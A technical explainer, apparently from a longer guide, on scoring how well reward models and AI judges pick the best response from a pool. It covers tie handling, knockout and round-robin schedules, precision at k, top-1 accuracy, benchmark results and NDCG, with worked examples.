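The fairest way to score a tie is to average the metric over every way of breaking it. Suppose a judge gives four responses scores of 80, 80, 80 and 60, and their gold grades are 4, 3, 1 and 0. A random choice among the three tied responses has an expected grade of (4 + 3 + 1) / 3 = 2.67. A random choice from all four would average 2, and the best response is worth 4, so recovery is (2.67 − 2) / (4 − 2), or 33%. Top-1 accuracy is also 33%, because one of the three tied responses is the best.

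If the evaluator's software breaks ties by file order, the same judge's recovery could be 100%, 50% or −50%, depending on which of the three responses comes first. If every pool in a dataset lists its best response first, a judge that gives all responses the same score will look perfect. Breaking each tie once at random removes this bias but adds noise.

The same rule works further down the ranking. If grades of 3 and above are acceptable, the first two places in the example could go to both acceptable responses or to either one of them plus the unacceptable one. Precision at 2 is therefore 100%, 50% or 50%, which averages 67%. For any metric that adds up values position by position, the evaluator can get the same answer without listing every possibility by giving each tied response the average value of its group.

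Averaging assumes that the product or training run will also break ties at random. If it uses a fixed rule instead, such as preferring the shorter response, the test should use the same rule. The rule must not depend on the gold labels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set the same condition for ties at a dataset-wide cutoff.

Published pairwise accuracies are hard to compare because researchers treat ties differently. Landesberg's judge scores 67.6% if we leave out tied pairs and 55.2% if we count each as half right. Averaging over tie-breaks gives the same 55.2%. If we count ties as wrong, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do, the judge scores about 20%. Evaluators should report the share of tied pairs with any accuracy figure.

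Offering the judge a finer scale may not help much. In a simulation with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg found that rounding scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8%. The bigger problem seems to be that the judge gives most responses to a prompt the same few values.

Scoring each response several times and averaging breaks many ties. With five scores per response, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29% on a sample of 500. But the judge's accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so breaking the ties must often have put a wrong response first. Scoring again only when the top responses had close scores gave almost the same accuracy, 51.0%, with 7.7 scores per prompt instead of 20.

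### Judges that only compare pairs

A judge that must choose between two responses seldom ties. On 7,000 pairs, Landesberg compared GPT-5's separate scores with its answers when it saw both responses together and had to say which was better. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% of pairs, and recovery in this best-of-2 setting rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Where the separate scores had tied but the gold labels differed, the direct comparison nearly always produced a choice, and 78.5% of those choices were right. GPT-5 could evidently see differences that its scores had hidden. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response, which raise the overall figures.)

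To rank more than two responses, an evaluator needs a way to choose which pairs the judge compares. In a round-robin, the judge compares every response with every other, and the evaluator ranks the responses by their number of wins, treating equal numbers as ties. This takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n responses. In a knockout, which *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) applies to AI judges, the evaluator pairs the responses at random, and the winner of each pair advances to the next round. Each comparison eliminates one response, so a knockout takes n − 1 comparisons.

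| Pool size | Round-robin comparisons | Knockout comparisons | Wins needed in a knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 4 |

For 500 prompts with 16 responses each, a round-robin takes 60,000 comparisons and a knockout takes 7,500. The order in which a judge sees two responses can affect its choice, so a careful evaluator runs each comparison in both orders, which doubles these numbers. If the two verdicts conflict, each response can get half a win in a round-robin. A knockout needs a winner, so the evaluator has to pick one at random or run the comparison again.

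In a knockout, one wrong verdict against the best response eliminates it, even if it would have beaten all the others. Suppose a judge picks the better response from any pair 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. The best of four responses must win twice, which has a probability of 0.9², or 81%. The best of 16 must win four times, which lowers the probability to 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

The arrangement of the comparisons matters as well as their number. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) goes through the pool in shuffled order, comparing the current leader with the next response and keeping the winner. Like a knockout, this takes n − 1 comparisons. But in a pool of 16, the first response must win 15 comparisons to be chosen, while the last needs to win only one. With the same 90% judge, the best response is chosen 46% of the time on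 average, compared with 66% in a knockout.

In a round-robin, the best response can lose a comparison and still finish first, but in a small pool it often doesn't. With four responses and the 90% judge, a best response that loses exactly one of its three comparisons finishes first only about 30% of the time if we break ties at random. Overall, the best response finishes first 80% of the time, slightly less often than in a knockout, even though the round-robin uses twice as many comparisons.

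Real judges err more often on close pairs. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's accuracy ranged from 66.3% on pairs with a small difference in quality to 94.1% on pairs with a large one. The best response is therefore most likely to lose to one that is nearly as good, so the loss in quality is smaller than the elimination rates suggest.

That may be one reason the two schedules perform so similarly in practice. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) tested two judges on mathematics problems with eight candidate solutions each. A knockout chose a correct solution 88.2% of the time with the smaller judge and 90.0% with the larger. Turning win-loss records into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, gave 88.5% and 90.3%. Repeating every comparison eight times and taking the majority verdict raised the knockout's results to 88.7% and 90.4%. However, a pool for these problems often holds several correct solutions,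 so a knockout can eliminate one and still choose another.

A knockout is a poor basis for any metric that depends on more than first place. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of 16 responses has a 47% chance of starting in the same half of the draw as the best, in which case it can't reach the final. Eight responses are eliminated in the first round, and the results give no reason to rank any of them above another. Precision at k for k above 1 and NDCG both need a round-robin, or at least enough comparisons to separate the responses near the top.

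Direct comparison also doesn't always beat separate scores when the pool has more than two responses. Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts with four responses each. Scoring each response separately took four judge calls per prompt and gave a recovery of 26.2%. A full round-robin took six calls and 2.4 times as much text, but gave only 12.3%. Limiting the judge to four comparisons per prompt, to match the number of calls, gave 14.5%. The three methods ranked in the same order with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, with recoveries of 79.8% for separate scores, 73.2% for four comparisons and 68.6% for the full round-robin.

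These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is far above the 21.0% in the main study, so the sizes of the differences deserve little trust. Another of Landesberg's analyses gave a result in the opposite direction. Recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% when it ranked four responses by whatever comparisons were available, but almost none of the 3,741 prompts had all six comparisons. A good best-of-2 result therefore doesn't guarantee a good result for larger pools, and the evaluator should test the judge with the pool size and schedule that the product will use.

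For small pools, one set of round-robin verdicts is enough to test both schedules. Four responses can be paired in only three ways in the first round, so the evaluator can replay the knockout under each pairing and average the results without calling the judge again.

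## Precision at k and top-1 accuracy

Once each pool has a ranking and pass/fail labels, the simplest way to grade the top is to count the acceptable responses there. Precision at k divides that count by k, and recall at k divides it by the number of acceptable responses in the whole pool:

precision at k = acceptable responses in the top k / k

recall at k = acceptable responses in the top k / acceptable responses in the pool

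Precision at k is the fraction of the top k responses that are good, and recall at k is the fraction of all good responses that appear in the top k. The evaluator computes both for each prompt, then averages each across prompts.

Top-1 accuracy measures only how often the best response ranks first, so it needs no threshold for "acceptable". If several responses tie for the highest gold label, ranking any of them first should count as correct.

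Suppose a gold score of 5 or more is acceptable in the pool of eight from the first section, so that r1, r2 and r3 pass. Overseer A ranks them r3, r2, r1, and overseer B ranks them r1, r2, r3. Both have 100% precision at k = 1 and k = 3, and their recall is 33% at k = 1 and 100% at k = 3. But top-1 accuracy is 0% for A and 100% for B.

### Chance level and ceiling

For any k, the expected precision of a random ranking is the share of acceptable responses in the pool, here 3/8 or 37.5%. Its expected recall is k divided by the pool size, and its expected top-1 accuracy is 1/8 or 12.5%.

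When a pool has fewer than k acceptable responses, precision at k can't reach 100%, because even a perfect ranking must include unacceptable responses in its top k. This pool has three acceptable responses, so the highest possible precision at k = 5 is 3/5, or 60%, which A and B both reach. Recall is also limited when k is smaller than the number of acceptable responses. At k = 1 it can't exceed 33% here, because the top position can hold only one of the three.

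Averaging precision at k over prompts combines scores with different chance levels and ceilings. In pools of 16 with k = 4, if half the prompts have two acceptable responses and half have ten, random ranking averages 37.5% and perfect ranking 75%. An overseer that averages 66% may look mediocre, but it has achieved 28.5 of the 37.5 points of possible improvement over random ranking, or 76%. Evaluators should therefore report the chance level and the ceiling beside the score.

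Top-1 accuracy can't show much difference between judges that already score close to the maximum possible. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that gives an AI judge a written procedure and a library of rubrics and checking tools. In one test, the judge had to pick a correct solution from ten attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Perfect selection would have succeeded on 97.9% of the problems. Skill-RM succeeded on 97.8% and the same judge without the procedure on 97.7%, so the test couldn't show whether the procedure helped.

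If a pool has no acceptable responses, every overseer's precision is zero and recall is undefined. The evaluator should keep such prompts in the precision average and report how many it excludes from the recall average.

### Choosing k and the threshold

k should equal the number of responses selected. That is 1 if a product shows one answer, 3 if a developer fine-tunes on the best three per prompt, and 5 if a person reviews a shortlist of five. For a dataset-wide cut, k is the total number kept across all prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested such a cut on 541 prompts with six responses each, using software to check whether each response followed its instructions. They kept the top 30%, so k was 974, and precision at k was the share of those 974 responses that passed the check. It fell by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points for six reward models when the researchers subtracted each prompt's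 reference average from the scores of its responses.

In the HelpSteer experiment, the same subtraction lowered the quality of the selected set at every cut from 10% to 70%, but the loss was largest at 10% for five of the six models. A developer who hasn't settled on a cut should therefore compute the metric at several values of k.

On a single prompt, precision and recall always rank overseers in the same order, because they divide the same count by different constants. Their averages over several prompts can rank overseers differently. In this example, two new overseers, C and D, each select four responses to each of two prompts.

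| Prompt | Acceptable responses in the pool | Acceptable in C's top four | Acceptable in D's top four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

D has higher average precision than C (50% versus 37.5%), but lower average recall (25% versus 62.5%). If all the selected responses go into a training set, D is better because it supplies four acceptable ones and C supplies only three. If a person picks the final answer from each shortlist, C is better because both of its shortlists contain an acceptable response.

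The threshold should also depend on the intended use. A response could reasonably pass if the developer would be content for it to reach a user or enter the training set. The choice of threshold can determine whether two overseers tie, as it does in the original pool.

| Gold score needed to pass | Chance level | A's precision at 1 | B's precision at 1 | Precision at 3, both overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
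| 5 | 37.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 25% | 0% | 100% | 67% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0% | 100% | 33% |

With the threshold at 7, only the best response passes, so precision at 1 equals top-1 accuracy. At k = 3, A and B select the same three responses, so they tie at every threshold.

A strict threshold can separate overseers that tie under a lenient one. But it also leaves more prompts with no acceptable response and makes the result depend on fine distinctions between good answers, where gold labels are often least reliable. The evaluator should fix the threshold before seeing any overseer's results, since trying several makes it easy to find one that favors a preferred overseer.

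### Errors that don't change the score

Precision at k doesn't depend on the order of the top k responses or on how bad a wrong inclusion is. With the threshold at 5, an overseer whose top three are r1, r2 and r4 has the same 67% precision as one whose top three are r1, r2 and r8, even though r4 missed the threshold by one point and r8 is the worst response in the pool. The average gold score of the three is 5.67 in the first case and 4.33 in the second. Where some errors are dangerous, the evaluator can separately count the top k responses that contain dangerous errors.

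The order of responses below position k doesn't affect the score either. The overseer from the first section that ranks r1, the best response, last still has r2 and r3 in its first two places. Its precision at 2 is therefore 100% and its recall at 2 is 67%, the same as for a perfect ranking.

Top-1 accuracy detects that mistake but overstates its severity. This overseer would show users the second-best response, yet it scores 0%, the same as one that shows them the worst. Top-1 accuracy is most informative when only one response is right, and the best-known reward model benchmarks are built around that case.

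### Benchmarks with one right answer

When a pool has one right response and several wrong ones, precision at 1, recall at 1 and top-1 accuracy are the same number. Benchmark papers usually call it best-of-n accuracy.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 questions in six subsets. In five of them, each question comes with one right and three wrong responses, so random choice scores 25%. Malik and colleagues used four responses instead of two partly to lower this chance level. They tested AI judges in two ways, by asking for the best of the four and by asking for a separate rating of each response from 1 to 10, and reported whichever score was higher. When the right response tied for the top rating, the judge got one point divided by the number of tied responses, which is the average result of breaking the tie at random.

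The sixth subset, Ties, holds the 102 questions with several right answers, and its score combines the two checks described earlier. The headline figure is the plain average of the six subset scores, so it isn't purely a top-1 accuracy. It also gives more weight to questions in small subsets. One Ties question counts almost five times as much as one of the 495 questions in Focus, the subset that tests whether responses stay on topic.

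RewardBench 2 results from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can use different questions and formats. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties, uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 questions for development, and tests on the other 1,263. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the 633 mathematics and safety questions and turns each one into three comparisons, because its judges compare pairs. If a judge must win all three comparisons to get credit, random guessing earns credit on 12.5% of questions, rather than the usual 25%.

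Some benchmarks test more than the choice of the best response. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which covers long research reports in groups of two, three or four, also measures how often an overseer puts a whole group in the right order. A random ranking of four reports is correct one time in 24. The test is demanding, but it counts a mistake in last place as heavily as one in first place. A and B would both fail it on the pool of eight.

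### What pairwise accuracy implies about best-of-four accuracy

To choose the right response from four, an overseer must rank it above each of the three wrong ones. If the overseer gets 90% of those comparisons right and its errors are independent, it chooses correctly with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%. An overseer with high pairwise accuracy could therefore still choose wrongly on more than a quarter of prompts.

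But the errors are not independent, and top-1 accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. A hundred prompts give 300 comparisons, and an overseer with 90% accuracy gets 30 of them wrong. It chooses correctly on 70 prompts if those errors fall on 30 different prompts, and on 90 if they all fall on ten prompts where it ranks the right response last. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the bottom of that range.

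Real errors tend to cluster for two reasons. Some prompts are harder than others, so an overseer that fails one comparison is more likely to fail the next. A reward model also uses the same score for the right response in all three comparisons, so if that score is too low, the response can lose several of them. Because of this shared score, a reward model that assigns scores at random ranks the right response first 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% for independent coin flips.

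Zhou and Li (2026) report in *RMGAP* that the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B got 70.0% of pairs right on their benchmark. Its best-of-four accuracy was 49.2%, compared with the roughly 34% expected if its errors were independent.

### Best-of-n accuracy in RMB and RMGAP

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced best-of-n lists alongside ordinary pairs, using real users' prompts. Each list has a winner and at least two losers, and an overseer gets credit only if it prefers the winner to every loser. The gold judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with human annotators on 75% to 78% of a sample of pairs. The result isn't quite top-1 accuracy over the full pool, because the winner only has to outscore the losers in its own list and one prompt can have several winners. The number of losers also varies, so there is no single chance level.

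None of the responses in RMGAP is bad. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses in different styles and four versions of the prompt, each worded so that a different response fits. In one item about armed robbery, a request for a precise legal definition suits a short, formal response, and a request for a talk to teenagers at a safety workshop suits a long, casual one. An overseer with a fixed preference, such as for longer answers, would choose correctly for exactly one of the four versions and in half the pairs. A high score therefore requires attention to what the prompt asks for. However, language models wrote all the prompts and responses, so results could differ on real users' requests.

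| Benchmark | Overseer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-n accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMB, helpfulness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| RMB, helpfulness | GPT-4o | 81.5% | 63.9% |
| RMB, harmlessness | GPT-4o | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| RMB, harmlessness | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| RMB, harmlessness | ArmoRM | 66.3% | 49.7% |
| RMB, harmlessness | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1% | 29.9% |
| RMGAP | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
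| RMGAP | Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 49.3% |

The two benchmarks' figures aren't comparable, but the RMB figures in the table show how little pairwise accuracy can reveal about selecting the best response. On harmlessness, ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro were almost level on pairs but 20 points apart on lists. This is probably partly because ArmoRM, a reward model, gives each response one score, while Gemini judged each pair separately, so its verdicts had more chances to be inconsistent. With four losers, random scores would put the winner first 20% of the time, while a separate coin flip for each pair would do so only 6% of the time. RMB also built its pairs and lists separately, so some of the gap may come from the choice of responses.

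On RMGAP, the best of 24 overseers was Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose model that ranked all four responses in one answer. Its 49.3% was practically the same as Skywork's 49.2%. But when Zhou and Li reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, Skywork gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. Average accuracy can't show that kind of instability. (A change anywhere among the four positions counts, so the first choice was more stable than these figures suggest.)

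On RMGAP, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored each response separately and got only 43.8% of pairs and 20.0% of best-of-four choices right, which is worse than guessing. RMGAP gives credit only when the right response scores strictly higher, so ties count as errors and probably account for much of the shortfall.

### Scores on RewardBench 2 since its release

When RewardBench 2 came out in June 2025, the highest score was 77.2%, from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A year later, Chen and colleagues published a comparison that included several higher results.

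| Overseer | RewardBench 2 score, June 2026 comparison |
|---|---|
| Skill-RM, using Qwen3.5-27B | 85.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B as a plain judge | 81.1% |
| GPT-4o as a plain judge | 64.9% |

Skill-RM reached 86.0% using extra material for individual questions, which the benchmark doesn't normally supply. The comparison leaves out the strongest general-purpose models of 2026, so these figures don't establish the limit of what AI judges can do. In September 2026, *PoEM* (2026) still used Skywork's 84.1% as a reference point and reported scores of 61% to 76% for five smaller models from the same family.

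Averages on this benchmark can hide large differences. When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4 and the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B both averaged 76.5%, but Claude scored 8.6 points higher on factuality and 6.9 lower on safety. Both scored only 41.9% on precise instructions, such as answering without a particular letter. That subset was still hard for many overseers in October 2026. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports 55.0% for a judge built on a four-billion-parameter model, against 41.9% for the best other model in its comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.3% at the benchmark's release.

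High scores on public benchmarks may also reflect familiarity with the questions. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) looked for signs of this in Skywork's models using 154 questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench. The prompts told models to repeat their answer letter five times, which doesn't affect whether an answer is right. After Wang removed the instruction and the repeated letters, the accuracy of Skywork's flagship model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost 4.6 to 5.9 points.

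The flagship is a different version from the one that scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2. That version lost 4.6 points in Wang's test, the smallest drop of the five. The result suggests that the flagship had adapted to JudgeBench's format but doesn't show how, and Skywork hasn't released the training data that could settle it. RewardBench 2's questions and answers have been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on them. An evaluator can avoid that risk by building pools from a product's own prompts and keeping them private.

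## Normalized discounted cumulative gain for graded quality

Precision at k gives every acceptable response the same credit and ignores the order of the top k. NDCG uses graded labels and gives higher positions more weight. Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed it for search engines in 2002 because pass/fail labels gave a system as much credit for finding a marginal document as for finding an excellent one.

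### Computing the score

Each response has a gain, which is a number for its value. The simplest choice is the gold score itself. The evaluator multiplies each gain by a discount that shrinks down the ranking, adds up the results, and divides by the sum that the perfect ranking would get:

DCG = sum over all positions of gain / log2(position + 1)

NDCG = DCG / DCG of the perfect ranking

The table shows what each position contributes for overseers A and B from the first section, with the gold score as the gain.

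| Position | Discount | Perfect ranking | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 7.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 0.631 | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.431 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 0.356 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.333 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.315 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Sum | | 17.21 | 16.21 | 17.13 |

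A's NDCG is 16.21 / 17.21, or 0.942, and B's is 0.995. The two overseers tied on pairwise accuracy, but B scores higher on NDCG because A's errors are at the top of its ranking.

NDCG@k counts only the top k positions by stopping both sums at position k. A scores 0.714 at k = 1 and 0.925 at k = 3, and B scores 1 at both.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally divided each gain by log2(position) from the second position on. Since log2(2) is 1, the first two positions had equal weight, so an overseer that swapped the best and second-best responses would get a perfect score. This makes the original formula unsuitable for best-of-n selection. Dividing by log2(position + 1) avoids this problem.

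### What the logarithmic discount guarantees

*A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2013) proved that as a single list grows longer, NDCG approaches 1 for every ranking method, including a random one. This happens because the discount falls so slowly that the top positions become a tiny part of the total weight. First place has 25% of the weight in a list of eight and about 6.5% in a list of 64.

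They also proved that NDCG can still distinguish two substantially different ranking methods, almost certainly scoring the same one higher on every large enough dataset. The proof assumes a smoothness condition and that the items are drawn independently from one source. Discounts that fall much faster than 1/position lack this guarantee. On real search data, with 5,000 documents for each of 40 queries, a discount that halved at every position gave a random ranking about the same score as two trained ranking models. The logarithmic discount separated the three clearly, although their scores were close together.

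By the same reasoning, a fixed k is a bad choice for one very long list, because a handful of positions never gives a stable result. Most tests of overseers avoid this problem by averaging over hundreds of short lists. The theorem doesn't show that logarithmic weights suit best-of-n selection.

### Choosing the gain

Many evaluators use 2^g − 1 as the gain, where g is the gold score, so that excellent responses count for much more than good ones. In the pool of eight, the gains become 127, 63, 31, 15, 7, 3, 1 and 0. The choice of gain affects A's score much more than the choice of discount does.

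| Gain | Discount | A's NDCG | B's NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1/log2(position + 1) | 0.942 | 0.995 |
| g | 1/position | 0.903 | 0.994 |
| 2^g − 1 | 1/log2(position + 1) | 0.751 | 0.999 |
| 2^g − 1, after dividing gold scores by 7 | 1/log2(position + 1) | 0.921 | 0.996 |

In a pool of eight, the largest discount is only about three times the smallest, while the exponential gain makes the best response worth 127 times as much as the second-worst. The result also depends on the units, as the last row shows. Dividing every gold score by 7 puts the scores between 0 and 1, where 2^g − 1 is almost a straight line, and most of the effect disappears. Evaluators who use this gain should therefore also report the label scale.

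The choice of gain function can change which overseer scores higher. Suppose a pool has four responses with gold grades of 4, 3, 3 and 0. Overseer E ranks them in the order 4, 0, 3, 3, and overseer F ranks them in the order 3, 3, 4, 0. If the gain is the grade g itself, F has the higher normalized score, 0.932 to 0.919. If the gain is 2^g − 1, E has the higher score, 0.939 to 0.825.

Both calculations assume that the intervals between grades mean something. Written definitions usually establish that a 4 is better than a 3, but they don't say by how much. Using the grade as the gain makes the step from 3 to 4 worth as much as the step from 0 to 1, and using 2^g − 1 makes it worth eight times as much. Järvelin and Kekäläinen call any such choice "inherently quite arbitrary". In their test of five search systems on 20 topics, two systems changed places when they replaced equal gains for all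 relevant documents with gains of 1, 10 and 100. (The discount mattered as well. A different system came first when they removed it, but their lists were 200 documents long.)

An evaluator can make the choice of gain function less arbitrary by asking how many lower-graded responses the developer would trade for one higher-graded response. If one response with a grade of 4 is worth two with a grade of 3, a grade of 4 should get twice the gain. If nobody can answer that question, it makes sense to compute NDCG with both a flat gain and a steep one. If the same overseer scores higher both times, the choice doesn't matter for the comparison.

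Published NDCG scores are hard to compare unless the gain function is reported. *sklearn.metrics.ndcg_score* uses the gold scores directly as gains, so anyone who wants exponential gains has to convert the labels first.

### Correcting for chance

A random ranking of the same pool averages 0.804, so a score of 0.942 is less impressive than it sounds. Each position in a random ranking has an expected gain of 3.5, the pool's average. The discounts add up to 3.95, so the expected DCG is 13.84, or 80.4% of the perfect ranking's 17.21. Even ranking the responses from worst to best scores 0.608.

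Rescaling the score so that random ranking gets 0 and perfect ranking gets 1 makes it easier to interpret:

chance-corrected NDCG = (NDCG − random) / (1 − random)

This gives 0.70 for A, 0.98 for B and −1 for the reversed ranking. With exponential gains, a random ranking averages 0.633, and A's corrected score is only 0.32. When k = 1 and the gain is the gold score, the corrected score for a prompt equals recovery. For A, it is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 43%.

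*Personalized RewardBench* shows how NDCG can mislead because even random rankings score high. The paper used NDCG with exponential gains to compare six reward models' ranking by benchmark accuracy with their ranking by the quality of their best-of-16 choices. The new benchmark scored 0.918, and two earlier ones scored 0.702 and 0.659. A random order of the six models would average about 0.70, so the two earlier benchmarks did no better than chance.

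The score of 0.918 is less impressive than it looks, because with these gains any ranking that puts the best model first scores at least about 0.90, whatever the order of the other five. A random ranking puts the best model first one time in six. Rank correlation, which gives all positions equal weight, was only 0.26 for the same comparison.

### Negative gains, missing good responses and ties

If the gold judge is a reward model, some gold scores may be negative, and NDCG can then score an imperfect ranking above the perfect one. Suppose we subtract 5 from every gold score in the pool of eight. The quality differences stay the same, but the perfect ranking's DCG becomes −2.55 and A's becomes −3.55. A's NDCG is therefore 1.39, higher than the perfect ranking's 1.

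The chance correction solves this problem too, when the gain is the gold score. We can write it in terms of the sums:

chance-corrected NDCG = (DCG − random DCG) / (perfect DCG − random DCG)

Adding a constant to every gain changes all three sums by the same amount, so the constant cancels and A still gets 0.70. Plain NDCG does change, even when every score stays positive. For example, labeling the pool 1 to 8 instead of 0 to 7 raises A's NDCG from 0.942 to 0.953.

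If every response to a prompt has a gain of 0, the perfect DCG is also 0 and NDCG is undefined. Suppose this happens on 20% of prompts and an overseer averages 0.90 on the rest. Its overall score is 0.90 if the evaluator leaves those prompts out, 0.72 if they count as 0, and 0.92 if they count as 1. The choice makes results from different datasets hard to compare, though it doesn't change which of two overseers scores higher on the same prompts.

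When all the responses in a pool are equally good, every ranking gets an NDCG of 1, which raises the average without testing the overseer. NDCG also doesn't show whether a pool contains any good responses. If the best response has a grade of 1 out of 4, an overseer that ranks it first can score 1 while the user gets a bad answer. Reports should therefore include the average gold score of the overseer's first choices alongside NDCG.

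For tied scores, the evaluator can average over tie-breaks, as before. The earlier judge that scored four responses 80, 80, 80 and 60 then gets an NDCG of 0.889. A judge that gave all four the same score would still get 0.801, the average for a random ranking, and its chance-corrected score would be 0. scikit-learn's NDCG function averages over ties by default. A faster setting skips this step but gives wrong results when scores tie. In the documentation's example, it changes a score of 0.75 to 0.5.

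### Averaging over prompts

NDCG divides each prompt's DCG by that prompt's own maximum, so every prompt has the same weight in the average, however much its responses differ in quality. Suppose the responses to one prompt have gold grades of 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the responses to another have 4, 4, 4 and 3. An overseer that ranks the first set perfectly but puts the 3 first in the second set gets an NDCG of 1 on the first prompt and 0.942 on the second.

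Correcting each prompt's score for chance gives the second prompt far too much weight. The overseer's only mistake was to prefer a response one grade below the best, but a random ranking of that prompt's pool already scores 0.979, so the overseer's corrected score on it is −1.71 and its average over the two prompts is −0.36.

Adding up the differences from random across prompts before dividing works better. The overseer's DCG is 1.44 above random on the first prompt and 0.36 below random on the second, for a total of 1.08. A perfect overseer would score 1.44 and 0.21 above random, for a total of 1.65. The combined score is 1.08 / 1.65, or 0.65. Prompts where the ranking makes a big difference count for more, and prompts with identical responses add nothing to either total.

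### NDCG as a grade for overseers

Researchers have rarely used NDCG to grade reward models or AI judges. Even *DeepResearch RewardBench*, which has complete gold rankings, uses other metrics. Wen and colleagues computed NDCG over five responses per prompt as one of several candidate metrics that a later section compares.

The most direct use is in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which trained small reward models to rank five explanations of why one sentence supports, contradicts or has no bearing on another. A person wrote the best explanation, and templates supplied four worse ones, the last of which was nonsense about penguins or elephants. The table compares four ways of training the same model.

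| Training method | NDCG@1 | NDCG@5 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, which predicts each quality label | 0.682 | 0.789 | 0.512 |
| RankNet, which compares pairs | 0.745 | 0.856 | 0.682 |
| ApproxNDCG, which uses a smoothed version of NDCG | 0.768 | 0.874 | 0.721 |
| ListNet, which compares the whole list at once | 0.812 | 0.912 | 0.798 |

ListNet scored highest on every measure, so training on an approximation of NDCG didn't produce the best NDCG. How these scores compare with chance depends on the gain. For five responses graded 0 to 4, a random ranking averages 0.805 at k = 5 if the gain is the grade, and 0.718 if it is 2^g − 1. The first figure is higher than the regression model's 0.789, although that model's rank correlation was clearly better than chance.

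The exact numbers may be unreliable. The paper gives two different NDCG@5 scores, 0.996 and 0.891, for what appears to be the same combination of another model and ListNet. It also reports identical results for two different models with each of the other three methods. The templates also make the task easy, and four larger models ranked every list perfectly.

Bailleux and colleagues also point out that NDCG doesn't measure the size of the gaps between a model's scores. In one of their examples, a regression model gives five responses scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48. The order is perfect, so NDCG is 1, but the gaps are so small that reinforcement learning gets a very weak signal. In their experiments, training with the regression model's scores never converged, while training with ListNet's converged in 1,000 steps. They attribute this to the small gaps, but the gaps may not be the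 whole explanation. The regression model also ranked responses less accurately, and multiplying its scores by a constant would widen the gaps without changing the order.

### Training on NDCG

NDCG is more common as a training objective, but gradient descent can't optimize it directly. A small change in the scores usually leaves the order, and therefore NDCG, unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero.

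LambdaRank gets around this by training on pairs and weighting each pair by how much NDCG would change if the two responses swapped places. In a perfect ranking of the pool of eight, with the gold score as the gain, the top pair gets about 20 times the weight of the bottom pair, or more than 1,300 times with exponential gains. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) uses LambdaRank to train an overseer, a selector that ranks a model's sampled answers by features such as their length.

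Other work uses ranking losses to train the language model that writes the responses, without a separate reward model. *LiPO* (2024) describes the general approach, listwise preference optimization. Each prompt comes with several labeled responses, and training raises the probability of the better ones relative to the others. Its best-known version uses LambdaRank's weights.

Another solution is to replace the ranking with a smooth approximation. Zhou, Wang and Yu (2024) do this with a differentiable sorting network in *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking*. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) use a different approximation in *Ordinal Preference Optimization* and compare it with other losses. They train Mistral-7B on prompts with eight responses each, labeled by a reward model, and measure how often AI judges and reward models prefer the trained model's answers to those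 of the starting model.

| Training objective | Average win rate over four tests |
|---|---|
| Only the best and worst response | 67.38% |
| ApproxNDCG | 77.50% |
| All pairs, equally weighted | 78.25% |
| LambdaRank | 80.71% |
| Ordinal Preference Optimization | 80.85% |

Most of the improvement came from using more of the responses. Weighting the top more heavily added at most 2.6 points over equally weighted pairs, and ApproxNDCG did slightly worse than equal weighting. These win rates measure the trained models' answers, so they don't show how well NDCG grades an overseer.

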